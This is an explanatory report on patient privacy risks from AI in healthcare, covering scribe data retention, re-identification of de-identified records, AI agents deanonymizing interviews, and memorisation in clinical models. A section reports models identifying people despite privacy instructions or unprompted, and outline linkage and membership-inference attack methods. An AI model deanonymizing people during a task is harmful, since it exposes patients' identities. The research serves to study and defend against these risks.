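Hardly any of the reported breaches concern AI. The largest one reported in the first months of 2026 was at TriZetto Provider Solutions, which handles medical billing, and it affected 3,433,965 people (TechTarget, 2026). In March, HHS (2026) announced a settlement over a breach affecting 15 million people at MMG Fusion, whose software health providers use to communicate with patients. The HHS breach portal does not record whether a company sells AI, so it does not show how often AI vendors lose data. In one case in 2024, Serviceaide, which sells AI software for help desks,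 exposed information about 483,126 patients of Catholic Health, a hospital group in western New York, because it had left a database open to the internet, a mistake any company could make.

An AI scribe company seems to carry the same risks as a clinic's other business associates. There is no good evidence that it is more likely to be hacked than a billing company. But its records of patient visits reveal more than bills do, and there will be more of them to steal because nearly a third of physician practices now use AI scribes, according to KFF Health News' *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?*.

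If data is stolen, patients may not find out for some time. Abridge's agreement gives it up to 30 days after discovering a breach to send the clinic a written report. The clinic then has up to 60 days to notify patients.

An AI company's employees can also look at patient data they shouldn't. Hospitals have always had this problem with their own staff, but they have less control here because they can't discipline another company's employees. Microsoft and Suki both restrict access to a small group. A patient can't check this, and a hospital can only if its contract allows an audit or the company shares its access logs.

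Some patients would feel just as betrayed by a reuse that breaks no rule. Hospitals may want to keep recordings, for example to train doctors or to document aggressive behaviour by patients (McDermott, *All about AI scribes*). A patient who agreed to be recorded for note-taking might be surprised to find the recording used as evidence against him. Dayton Children's Hospital has been sued over recordings that the company Abridge allegedly used to improve its products, as Van Alstin (2026) reports in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*.

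A court or an opposing lawyer can also demand any data that still exists. Suki told the psychiatrists' association that its stored files are not "discoverable", meaning that the other side in a lawsuit could not obtain them, but a company's claim doesn't settle that. Microsoft more cautiously tells customers that this depends on their own policies, their record system and local law. Deleting recordings is much better protection than either statement, since a deleted recording can't be handed over.

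But deletion has a downside for patients, who may want the recordings themselves. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes one patient's legal fight to get the recording of a telehealth visit. The children's clinics that use Abridge refuse such requests, partly because other people may be audible. Their reasons are sensible, but for 30 days a software company holds a recording of a family's visit that the family can't have.

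### Which flows are new

Models that run on the hospital's own systems, such as the HIV score, don't send patient data anywhere new, and a tool on rented servers that already hold the records changes very little. Hospitals have long sent patient information to outside specialists and contractors, and sending scans or text to a cloud-hosted model expands that practice. For these tools, Hatherley and Pruski's side has the stronger argument, provided that the company does the job and deletes its copy of the data.

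The scribe is a harder case because it has a real predecessor that a scribe company might cite, the human typist. For decades doctors have sent dictated notes to transcription companies, mostly without telling patients, and those companies have lost data too. In 2023, hackers took information about roughly nine million people from one of them, Perry Johnson & Associates. But the typist received only the doctor's summary, and a scribe company receives much more. It may also use the recording to improve a product for other customers, which is new, and whether it does so depends on the contract. The same scribe could therefore call for a brief mention to patients at one clinic and a request for their permission at another.

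When a clinician enters patient information into a public chatbot, the information goes to a company that has no obligations to the hospital. This is a new way to breach the old duty of confidentiality. Doctors have always been able to gossip about patients, but chatbots make it easier to disclose information to a company that can store it exactly and handle it under its own terms of service.

Bulk transfers of patient records for research were common long before AI. The Chicago deal and Foresight differ in that they result in a model, which may remain useful to its owner after the records are gone. Royal Free and Ascension were closer to ordinary contracting on a very large scale. Most of the damage in both cases came from not telling patients which company was getting their records and why. Patients would not have needed an explanation of AI.

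## Whether patients can be identified from data with the names removed

Some scribe companies may keep a copy of a patient's data after removing the identifying details, and HIPAA does not restrict what they do with it. The patient's main protection is then that nobody can tell whose data it is. The likelihood of re-identification, which means linking a de-identified record back to a named person, depends on what the record still contains and what other data its holder can compare it with.

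### How a record leads back to a name

Attackers mostly identify patients by linkage. They match the details left in a record, such as age, sex and diagnoses, against a source that gives names, such as a voter list, a news story or a social media page.

A few details can be enough to single a person out. Suppose a hospital serves 500,000 people and a record gives a patient's sex, his age in years and two diagnoses, one that affects 1 person in 100 and another that affects 1 in 500. Two sexes and about 80 possible ages make 160 groups, so roughly 3,125 people share his sex and age. About 31 of them also have the first diagnosis, and the expected number of other people who have both is about 0.06. The chance that he is the only person who fits the record is therefore about 94 percent. Safe Harbor, the HIPAA method that removes 18 listed kinds of identifier, would leave all four details in the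 record.

The calculation treats every age as equally common and the two diagnoses as independent, but neither is quite true. If everyone with the rarer condition also had the more common one, about six other people would match him. There are also far fewer people aged 85 than 35, so older patients are easier to single out.

Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, ran a fuller version of this calculation on 133,262 computer-generated patients. They imagined a doctor describing a case to a chatbot one detail at a time, starting with the patient's decade of age and sex, then adding diagnoses, medication and the year of the first visit. None of these details was on HIPAA's list. After seven details, half the patients shared their profile with fewer than four others. If the doctor mentioned the rarest details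 first, this took only four details. By the end, 64.6 percent of patients had a profile that no one else in the simulated population shared. A real city has more people than this population, so more of them would share each profile.

Even if the patient's details are unique, the attacker still needs a source that lists them with his name, and no public list shows everyone's age, sex and diagnoses. A voter list could at best narrow the search to the 3,125 people of his age and sex. Weatherhead and colleagues make the same point about their simulation, saying that an attacker would need the conversation, a database to compare it with, and some knowledge that sets the target apart. *PrivMeSA* (2026) describes a similar test, which counts how many of 205,504 emergency patients match the details a medical AI system sends to outside models. The emergency records are de-identified, so the test can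 measure how many patients match but can't name them.

A match is even less certain when the dataset leaves people out. A research dataset might include only one in 50 of the 500,000 people the hospital serves. Our patient could be the only person in it with his age, sex and more common diagnosis, even though 31 others in the area share all three. An attacker who found one of these 32 men in a news story and assumed he was the man in the dataset would be right about one time in 32.

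People who already know the patient don't face this problem. The man who told his doctor about his sleep, his break-up and his brother's drinking would be easy for his ex-partner to recognise in a nameless transcript. An employer who knew the dates of his hospital stay might recognise a record with much less personal detail, if it still contained those dates. Finding one known person's record is usually easier than putting names to a million records, as a company would have to do.

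### Earlier attacks

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney carried out the best-known linkage in the 1990s. Massachusetts had released state employees' hospital records without their names. For $20, Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived, and used his date of birth, sex and postal code to find his hospital records. She later estimated from the 1990 census that these three details would single out 87 percent of Americans. Weatherhead and colleagues cite a later analysis of the same census that put the figure at 61 percent.

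Postal code, birth date and sex are revealing together because they can form many more combinations than there are people in a postal code area. An area might contain 10,000 people, while 365 birthdays, 80 years and two sexes make 58,400 combinations, so each person would share their combination with 0.17 others on average. Safe Harbor blocks the attack that uses these details, which helped inspire the rule, by allowing only the year of birth and usually the first three digits of the postal code. In an area of 500,000 people, those details and sex would leave over 3,000 matches.

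Weld was also unusually easy to identify. The voter list covered only a little over half of Cambridge's residents, so another man could have had the same details. But Weld had collapsed in public, and newspapers had reported his hospital stay. In 2013 Sweeney used news stories about ordinary patients to match 35 of the 81 people named in them to hospital records that Washington State sold. Those records included the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician, and did not have to meet HIPAA's standard.

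Khaled El Emam and colleagues reviewed the published attacks in 2011 and found fourteen. On average, the attackers re-identified about a quarter of the records, and about a third when they attacked health data. But only two of the fourteen attacks were on data that met an existing standard for de-identification. One of those used health data, and it correctly identified 2 of about 15,000 patients. Most of the alarming results came from small tests on poorly protected data, so they are weak evidence of the risk to records that meet a standard. The single test on health data that did meet one is also weak evidence that the standards work.

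In 2019 Luc Rocher and colleagues addressed the argument that incomplete datasets protect people. Their statistical model estimates how likely it is that a person who matches a record is the only match in the whole population, even when the dataset covers only a small part of it. They calculated that 15 demographic details would correctly re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset, which seriously weakens the case for relying on sampling alone. However, the calculation assumes that the attacker has all 15 details with a name attached, and Safe Harbor would remove or blur some of the most useful ones, such as date of birth.

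### How much the tools remove

Doctors' notes are harder to de-identify than tables. A hospital can delete the column of names from a table, but in a note it has to find every name, date and place in the text. There are too many notes to check by hand, so hospitals mostly use software. Developers usually report the software's recall, the share of identifiers it finds, and its precision, the share of what it removes that was an identifier. Low recall exposes patients because identifiers stay in the notes, and low precision means the software is also deleting medical information.

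Three recent comparisons of de-identification tools used different kinds of clinical notes. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on hospital discharge summaries. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) used intensive-care nursing notes, among other collections. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) used 100 notes about children with cancer at Texas Children's Hospital.

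| Tool | Notes | Identifiers found | Removals that were identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small language model, trained on similar notes | Discharge summaries | 99% | 99% |
| Presidio, Microsoft's free tool | Discharge summaries | 91% | 61% |
| pyDeid, which uses fixed rules | Discharge summaries | 68% | 67% |
| A language model run inside the hospital, plus other detectors | Nursing notes | 99% | 54% |
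| Stanford/Penn de-identifier | Nursing notes | 96% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model | Children's cancer notes | 96% | 88% |
| Stanford's TiDE, without its usual list of patients' names | Children's cancer notes | 76% | 80% |

The rows for different notes are not strictly comparable, because each group of researchers counted errors in its own way. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, found this inconsistency throughout the research on language models that de-identify notes. They also found that the tools sometimes remove or change clinical facts, which the usual scores count the same as removing a harmless word.

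Claude Sonnet's 96 percent recall on the children's notes still meant 211 missed identifiers in 100 notes, or about two per note. Most identifiers in these notes are dates, and a missed date rarely reveals who somebody is. A missed surname may do so at once, but the overall percentage counts it the same as a missed date.

De-identification tools also do worse on notes unlike those they were developed on. In Posada, Datta and colleagues' *SHIELD* (2026), a benchmark of Stanford notes, a small model found 79 percent of hospital names in Stanford's notes but only 39 percent in an older collection from elsewhere. None of the four large language models tested found more than 66 percent of locations. Zambare and colleagues found that models trained on notes with American identifiers did substantially worse on names from other cultures. A patient whose name is unusual for the area may therefore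 get less protection, and the name would also be easier to trace.

### What the human checkers missed

To score a tool that removes identifiers, researchers compare its output with notes in which people have marked the identifiers. Palacios and colleagues found that the language models removed 414 items that the three trained annotators had not marked, including abbreviations for the hospital, names of buildings and codes for operating rooms. These counted as mistakes in the scoring. An expert checked 49 of them in context and judged that all 49 were identifiers.

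In ten of the notes, the team then marked every occurrence of the terms the expert had confirmed, which added 227 identifiers. On those notes, Claude Sonnet's recall with ordinary instructions fell from 97 percent to 85 percent, although its output had not changed. Telling the model which local terms to look for raised recall to 98 percent. Systems in which several models checked each other's work did no better than one model with good instructions.

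The team chose the ten notes because models and annotators disagreed most on them, so the fall would probably be smaller in an average note. Most of the missed terms identified the hospital rather than the child, but knowing the hospital can make it much easier to identify the child. A family raising money online for a child's rare cancer may publish the child's name, age, diagnosis and hospital together, which someone could use to link the note to the child.

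A de-identification tool said to catch 99 percent of identifiers catches 99 percent of those that somebody noticed. A hospital buying one should test it on the hospital's own notes and configure it to recognize the abbreviations used there.

Some methods make missed identifiers less harmful. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, describe a method called "hiding in plain sight", which replaces names with invented ones instead of blanks. If the software misses a real name, a reader can't tell it from the fakes. Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, tried a more drastic method on 102 intensive-care notes. They used a language model to remove the identifiers, then randomly swapped words for others of similar meaning. Only this combination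 kept the share of leaked identifiers below 10 percent, counting even a fragment of a name as a leak. But the swapping makes the notes less useful for research, and heavy swapping makes them nearly useless.

### What a stripped note still gives away

Even if the software finds everything on HIPAA's list, the note would still contain details about the patient's life. Ford and colleagues give the examples of someone who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift, and someone who left prison on a particular date. They also cite a study of discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals, which found that several records about the same patient reveal more than a single record does. Members of the public who took part felt that some details, such as the ages of a patient's children, should be shared only if the research needed them.

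Two teams in New York have tested whether software can identify patients from the data left after identifiers are removed. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, used three existing tools to remove identifiers from the notes of heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine. They then trained a model to match each note to the right person in a table of patients' demographic details. After the best tool had masked every identifier it recognised, the model still matched 9 percent of the notes.

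The conditions favoured the attacker. The model was trained on other notes stripped by the same tool, and it had access to the hospital's own table of several thousand patients. The team also chose notes rich in identifying details, because its first attempt, which simply took one note per patient, matched only 5 percent even before this masking. In one successful match, age, sex and city identified the patient because nobody else in the table shared all three. Safe Harbor requires the removal of cities, so that note had not met the legal standard. The 9 percent figure is good evidence that tools leave identifiers behind, but weaker evidence that proper de-identification fails.

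Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that removing a list of identifiers, as Safe Harbor does, can never be enough, because a patient's illnesses and habits are connected to who the patient is. In their example, a note about a pregnant patient who loves dressage has had the date of birth and postal code removed, but a reader can still infer that she is a woman of childbearing age who probably lives somewhere affluent. Keeping the medical facts that make notes useful also keeps clues to the patient's identity.

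Researchers took 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital, and removed identifying details with a widely used tool. They then trained a small language model to infer six facts from each note: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and neighbourhood income, and the year and month of the note. The model got the sex right more than 99.7 percent of the time. On a scale where guessing scores 50, it scored 78 at inferring the borough from a stripped note, compared with 83 from the full note and 59 from the diagnosis alone.

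The researchers then looked up everyone on the hospital's patient list who matched the inferred facts and picked one at random. At best, this found the right patient for 0.34 percent of notes, or about one in 300. Always guessing the most common answer for each fact would have done so for 0.0091 percent, or about one in 11,000.

Jiang and colleagues apply their rate to American cities and conclude that accepting it would expose more than 800,000 people. This overstates the risk because it assumes that every city dweller's notes are available to someone who also holds a complete list of patients. An attacker who already had such a list from a hospital would have little need for this method. The attacker in the experiment was also wrong about 299 times in 300 and could not tell which guess was right, which would matter to a blackmailer or an insurer, though perhaps not to someone looking for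 gossip.

In other ways the figure is too low. The model had only 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is tiny by current standards, and a real attacker would search for more clues instead of picking at random. The experiment shows that notes stripped of identifiers by a standard tool still carry information about identity, but it didn't measure how often a capable attacker would identify a patient from such a note.

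### Software that searches the web

Linkage used to take time and skill because someone had to find the named source and compare the details. AI agents, which are language models that can carry out tasks such as searching the web, can now do both. Researchers have tested this mainly on interviews and online posts, not on medical notes.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave ordinary AI tools 24 interviews with scientists. The interviews came from a set that Anthropic had published without names, in which professionals described how they used AI. The tools linked six of the 24 to particular published works, in some cases pointing to a single author. The models' safeguards did not reliably prevent this. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) similarly tests agents on anonymous online profiles that still include details such as institutions and interests.

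Li's test is limited because nobody can be sure who Anthropic's anonymous interviewees are. Wen and Li (2026) solved this in *AgentDoxx* by generating 822 interviews, each based on a real person whose name they knew. The five most successful AI setups named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of interviews. The researchers then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that the agents could identify. At least one agent still identified the person in 85.3 percent of that sample.

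The agents' confidence was also a fairly good sign of whether they were right. In six of the setups, highly confident answers were correct 89 to 97 percent of the time. An attacker could discard the doubtful answers and act on the rest, which was impossible with the random picks in the New York experiment.

However, Wen and Li chose people who had described themselves on Reddit, a discussion site, and linked to web pages about themselves. Among all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they found 43 matches they could verify, or 3.4 percent. That rate is a better guide for people who have not made themselves easy to find, although some other matches may have been correct but lacked enough evidence to confirm.

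A conventional medical note is probably harder to link to a person than either collection. Few patients publish their blood pressure or write publicly about their insomnia, whereas scientists publish their research. The transcript of a consultation is more like these interviews, because people talk about their jobs, families and travels. If the man in our example mentions the band he plays in, an agent might find him even if his doctor's finished note contains only "sleeping badly". Hospitals therefore have a reason to treat transcripts as riskier than finished notes, though nobody seems to have published a test of whether web searches can identify patients from de-identified consultations.

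Re-identification may also happen by accident. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 named the correct person in 16 of 20 test cases when its task did not involve identifying anyone. GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20 when asked to identify the person. An employee who asks an agent to summarise a transcript with the names removed might therefore get a name along with the summary. Wen and Li found that instructing agents to respect privacy reduced correct identifications from 75 to 22 percent in their sample. But in 37 percent of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had found it.

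### Scans and movement

Some medical data can identify people even when it contains no text. In 2019, Christopher Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reconstructed faces from the head MRI scans of 84 volunteers and used face-recognition software to match them to photographs of the same volunteers. The software's first choice was correct for 70 of them (83 percent). Finding one face among millions would be far harder, but most people have a photograph online with their name on it, to which a reconstructed face could be matched. Hospitals can blur or remove the face before they share a scan.

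Patients may be identifiable even from medical images that don't show their faces. In 2022 Kai Packhäuser and colleagues trained a model to judge whether two chest X-rays showed the same person, and it was right about 95 percent of the time. The model doesn't supply a name, but someone who already had a named X-ray, such as a hospital employee, might use it to find the same patient in a public research collection and read any other diagnoses recorded there.

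Patterns of movement can be distinctive too. In 2018 Liangyuan Na and colleagues used software to match people in a US national health survey to their record numbers, based on demographic details and activity-monitor data. It matched about 95 percent of adults and over 85 percent of children correctly. The software needed other activity data from the same people, already labelled with those numbers. A fitness company that knows its customers' names might have equivalent data, but a stranger wouldn't.

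Rules for judging risk mostly do not yet account for this kind of data. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* uses published attacks to rate the risk of datasets, but covers only tables because images and signals are more complicated.

### Voices

Recordings of consultations raise a separate problem, because people can be recognised by their voices. If a company cut every name and address out of the man's recording, his brother would still recognise him within seconds. Safe Harbor requires the removal of voice prints, the measurable features that distinguish one person's voice from another's, so a recording with unaltered voices is hard to describe as de-identified, even if nobody in it mentions a name.

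As with other linkage, a stranger trying to identify a patient by voice needs a named sample to compare with the recording, such as a voicemail greeting or an online video. False matches become more likely as the number of candidates grows. Suppose that software wrongly matches one pair of voices in 10,000. Among the 50 patients who visited a clinic on the day of the recording, it would almost certainly produce no false match. Among a million people it would produce about 100, and the attacker could not easily tell which match was the patient.

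In 2024, Daniela Wiepert and colleagues tried to identify speakers in shared collections of clinical speech recordings. The risk of identification was high when they had few voices to compare, and it fell as the number of voices and false matches grew. Recordings of connected speech, such as someone reading a passage, were easier to match than recordings of a single held vowel. An AI scribe records connected speech for the whole visit, and if the company stores the clinic's name and the date with the file, anyone trying to identify the patient has fewer voices to compare.

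If a company deletes the audio and keeps only the transcript, nobody can identify the patient by voice, but the other clues to the patient's identity remain. Software can also disguise a voice, but this may remove features that a doctor or researcher wants to study, such as a tremor.

### Why there are so few known attacks

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described here to show that they were possible. Cases in which someone re-identified medical records to harm a patient are very hard to find, which is evidence that such harm is uncommon. American hospitals have shared de-identified records for two decades, and if criminals had been profiting from them on a large scale, some victims would probably have found out.

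Criminals also have easier options than working out who a record belongs to once the name is removed, since most stolen hospital records already come with names.

The lack of known cases can't show that re-identification doesn't happen. Researchers publish their attacks, but others mostly don't. An employer or insurer who re-identified a patient would have reason to keep it secret, and a patient who lost a job offer as a result would have no way of tracing it to a hospital stay years earlier. HHS's breach portal would not help either, because it records breaches of protected health information, and de-identified data doesn't count as protected health information.

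In a 2021 case outside medicine, *The Pillar*, a Catholic news site, used commercially available data from a senior American priest's phone to report that he had used a gay dating app, and he resigned. The data didn't include his name, but the journalists had a particular person in mind, as an ex-partner or employer might, and were willing to do the work of identifying him.

Past experience is also becoming a poorer guide to the risk as re-identification gets easier. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* argues that anonymity held up historically because breaking it took a lot of effort, and that AI agents reduce that effort. A transcript that a company keeps today may still exist when much better tools are available. If a hospital has given away copies, it can't recall them to remove more identifying details.

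Ford and colleagues judge the risk from clinical text to be very low in Britain's secure data environments, where approved researchers work on de-identified records inside a controlled system, under rules on who may use the data and why. They also point out that withholding notes from research can harm patients. Much of what doctors know about mental illness, for example, exists only in free text, and research that ignores it will serve those patients badly.

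Their conclusion seems right, but it depends on the secure environment as much as on the missing names. It doesn't apply to a scribe company that keeps transcripts with the names removed on its own servers, where an employee may be able to search the web while reading them. HIPAA does not require the company to promise that it won't try to identify anyone. A hospital can require that promise in the contract and can also refuse to let the company keep the transcripts.

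## Whether a trained model can give away its patients

A scribe company could train its software on a year of transcripts and then delete them all. Nobody could then steal the transcripts or search them for clues to a patient's name, but the company would still have the model and could sell it to thousands of clinics. The patients' privacy would depend on what the model had retained from the transcripts.

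### What a model retains

Training adjusts a model's parameters step by step so that its output fits the training records better. Most of what this leaves in the parameters is patterns that many records share, such as the connection between smoking and lung cancer, and developers train medical models to learn these patterns. But training can also leave details of a particular record in the parameters, which researchers call memorisation, and those details may later appear in the model's output.

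Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, illustrate the difference. Doctors would want a model to suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. They would not want it to suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain, merely because that patient's record in the training data mentioned the disease.

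An attacker might get a model to reproduce part of a training record, which is called extraction. Membership inference reveals only whether a given person's record was in the training data, which the attacker works out from the model's behaviour. That can still do harm. If an attacker knows that a model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, learning that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Attribute inference means using a model to guess a sensitive fact about someone from facts the attacker already has.

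Attribute inference is the hardest attack to tell apart from the use of ordinary medical knowledge. In 2014 Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, partly from a patient's genes. They showed that an attacker with the model and some basic facts about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. But the attack could also work on people whose records were not in the training data, because the same genes affect everyone's dose. A model leaks a patient's record only if the attacker's guess about her would have been worse had the model been trained without it. She may still resent an accurate guess that didn't depend on her record, as the man in our example might resent his HIV score, but keeping her data out of the training set would not have prevented it.

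### Early attacks

Reza Shokri and colleagues showed in 2017 how to test whether a record was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on than about new ones. The attacker trains several imitation models on records of their own to learn what level of confidence indicates a training record, then queries the real model. The attack works best on overfitted models, which fit their training records much better than new patients. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, points out that models trained on a small hospital's patients often memorise a lot of their training data.

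In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model trained on web pages. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Results in medicine that year were milder. Eric Lehman and colleagues found that simple probes could not meaningfully extract patient information from a language model trained on hospital notes, though they thought stronger attacks might succeed. Abhyuday Jagannatha and colleagues measured leakage of up to 7 percent in models trained on clinical notes. Larger models leaked more than smaller ones, and models that write text leaked more than models that only fill in missing words.

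### Six tests on a model of hospital records

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a large set of one Boston hospital's de-identified records, which researchers can download once approved. The model treats each patient's record as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results, with markers for the time between them. Given the start of a sequence, it generates a continuation, much as Foresight does for patients in England. The team assumed that an attacker could only send the model prompts and read its output.

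Their second test is the most informative about sensitive diagnoses. It covers substance abuse, infectious diseases such as HIV and hepatitis, and mental illnesses such as schizophrenia. The team prompted the model with part of a patient's record, after removing codes directly related to the condition, and measured how often the condition appeared in the continuations. The shortest prompt contained only demographic facts, which for this model meant age, and the longest contained the first 50 codes.

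They scored the guesses by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

| Prompt | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| First 10 codes | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
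| First 20 codes | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| First 50 codes | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The team describes the results for age alone as near random. The 0.62 for substance abuse is a little better, but age alone would give anyone some idea of who is likely to have a drug or alcohol problem.

Even with 50 codes, the scores would not help an attacker much. The team flagged a patient when the condition appeared in more than 30 percent of the continuations. With age alone, this flagged nobody. With 50 codes, it flagged 202 people for mental illness. Of these, 72 percent did have a mental illness, but they were only 11 percent of all the patients who had one. For infectious disease, it flagged 23 people and was right about 41 percent of them. An attacker who has 50 codes from someone's hospital record also already knows a good deal about that person.

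The team doesn't count every correct guess as a leak. When one prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, the model predicted HIV in more than 30 percent of its continuations. They regard this as sound reasoning, because low counts are common in people with HIV. Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had left the emergency department shortly after arriving. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 percent of its continuations. The team found nothing in the prompt to justify this and marked the case for further investigation. The example is less clear than they suggest, since a doctor might also wonder about alcohol after repeated falls.

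Their fifth test investigates such cases by changing one personal detail and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. If a model predicts hepatitis C for a patient aged 52 but not for an otherwise identical patient aged 51 or 53, it has probably memorised one person's data. In the two cases they describe in most detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests the model was using general trends.

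The other four tests found little evidence of leakage. In the first, the team generated continuations for 3,000 training patients and compared them with what had really happened. Longer prompts brought the continuations closer to the truth, but the best matches were mostly routine blood tests with normal results. In the third, they tried to infer sensitive diagnoses from the model's internal summary of a record and did little better than chance. The fourth tested whether the model revealed who was in its training data, and found no statistically significant difference between those patients and others.

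The sixth test covered patients who are easier to single out. It found no memorised diagnoses among patients over 85. The team also prompted the model with ages and diagnoses that appeared only once in the training data, and two of these prompts produced worrying scores. But the sensitive diagnoses, dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, were in the prompts themselves, so anyone entering them would already have known the diagnosis.

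### Testing the tests

An audit that finds no leak is reassuring only if it can detect leaks when they exist. Tonekaboni and colleagues checked two of their tests on a toy model they had built to memorise, and both detected the memorisation. But the test for sensitive diagnoses did not compare patients in the training data with patients outside it, so it could not show how much of the 0.75 came from memorisation.

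Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, made that comparison. They trained their own model on 228,508 patients from the same Boston records and held back others. For each of 300 training patients with depression, they prompted the model with the shortest opening of the patient's record that matched no one else in the training data. Depression appeared in 16.4 percent of the continuations, compared with 16.8 percent for 300 patients with depression whom the model had never seen, so being in the training data made no detectable difference. The prompts were very short, however, and a diagnosis that came late in the record could fall outside the generated text.

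The team also trained a second model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. No medical knowledge can predict a random label, so a model that recovers it must have memorised something about that patient. Researchers call such planted secrets canaries. For patients in the training data, the AUROC for recovering the label rose from 0.512 early in training to a peak of 0.549. For other patients, it stayed at chance (0.5). To check that the test worked, the team overfitted a model to just 1,000 patients, and it recovered their labels almost perfectly.

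The large model therefore memorised faint traces of its patients' data. The overfitted model is a greater concern for small hospitals, although a competent developer would avoid overfitting a model so badly.

Few hospitals have staff who can run these tests. Eniolade gave AI agents a clinical model, patient data and written instructions for a security audit that included a membership inference attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their audits correctly, at total costs of $12 and $8 respectively. Hospitals therefore have little excuse for not testing their models, though an attacker could use the same agents.

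### Models that write notes and draw scans

Models that generate text have done worse. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an openly available language model on 10,000 records from Yale's hospitals to diagnose patients. They left the identifying details in to see what the model would memorise, then gave it the opening of each record and let it continue. The 10,000 outputs contained 3,192 identifying details that matched the patient's record, made up of 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

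This is strong evidence that training on notes with identifying details left in is dangerous, but the total probably overstates the leak. A detail that matches the record is correct, but the model may not have memorised it, because it can also guess someone's age or copy it from the opening of the note. An attacker would also need that opening.

Removing the identifiers first would have prevented much of this, though not all. The team read 200 outputs that clearly overlapped with the records and found 98 sensitive details outside the usual list of identifiers, such as histories of drug or alcohol abuse and mentions of relatives. They also tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained partly on de-identified hospital notes. Given the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a note, it reproduced at least 30 tokens in a row exactly for 15 percent of notes. The general model it was built from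 did so for 0.1 percent.

Stopping training early helped only partly. In the Yale experiment, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while the model's diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. Training raised the share of cases in which its first diagnosis was correct from 49 to 55 percent.

Membership inference worked much less well than extraction. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tested Llemr, a language model that answers questions about patients' records, on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 others. When they set their attack to wrongly flag only 1 percent of the others (100 pairs), it correctly flagged 146 training pairs, compared with 100 for random guessing. Rewording the questions, as a real attacker without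 the exact text would have to do, raised the number only to 159.

Image generators, which researchers use to make artificial scans for training other software, can copy much more. Salman Ul Hassan Dar and colleagues found that generators of CT, MRI and X-ray images had memorised about 37 percent of patients' scans, according to *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026). *RELICT-NI*, a study of artificial brain scans, classified 90 percent of the generated CT scans as copies of training scans, but only 10 percent of the images of blood vessels. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) notes that copying falls when the training set is larger or includes slightly altered versions of its images.

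A copied scan usually has no name attached, so an attacker would still have to link it to a person. These results also do not apply to a program that reports only whether a scan shows a tumour, because it cannot output a scan. An attacker could still try membership inference on such a program.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a trained model. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, D a set of records, and D′ the same set without one person's record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

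Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, any result that is likely with your record must be almost as likely without it. Epsilon (ε) sets how different the two probabilities may be, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. Smaller values mean more privacy.

Suppose delta is zero and an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a patient's record was in the training data. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model changes those odds by at most a factor of e^ε, so the attacker's certainty can't exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε). That limit is about 73 percent when epsilon is 1 and about 99.97 percent when epsilon is 8.

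At epsilon 8, the guarantee rules out very little. It describes the worst possible case, and real attacks usually do far less well, but that reassurance comes from testing the model rather than from the guarantee. Protection also depends on whether the guarantee covers a whole patient or a single note. If epsilon is 1 for each note, a patient with eight notes in the training data is protected only at epsilon 8.

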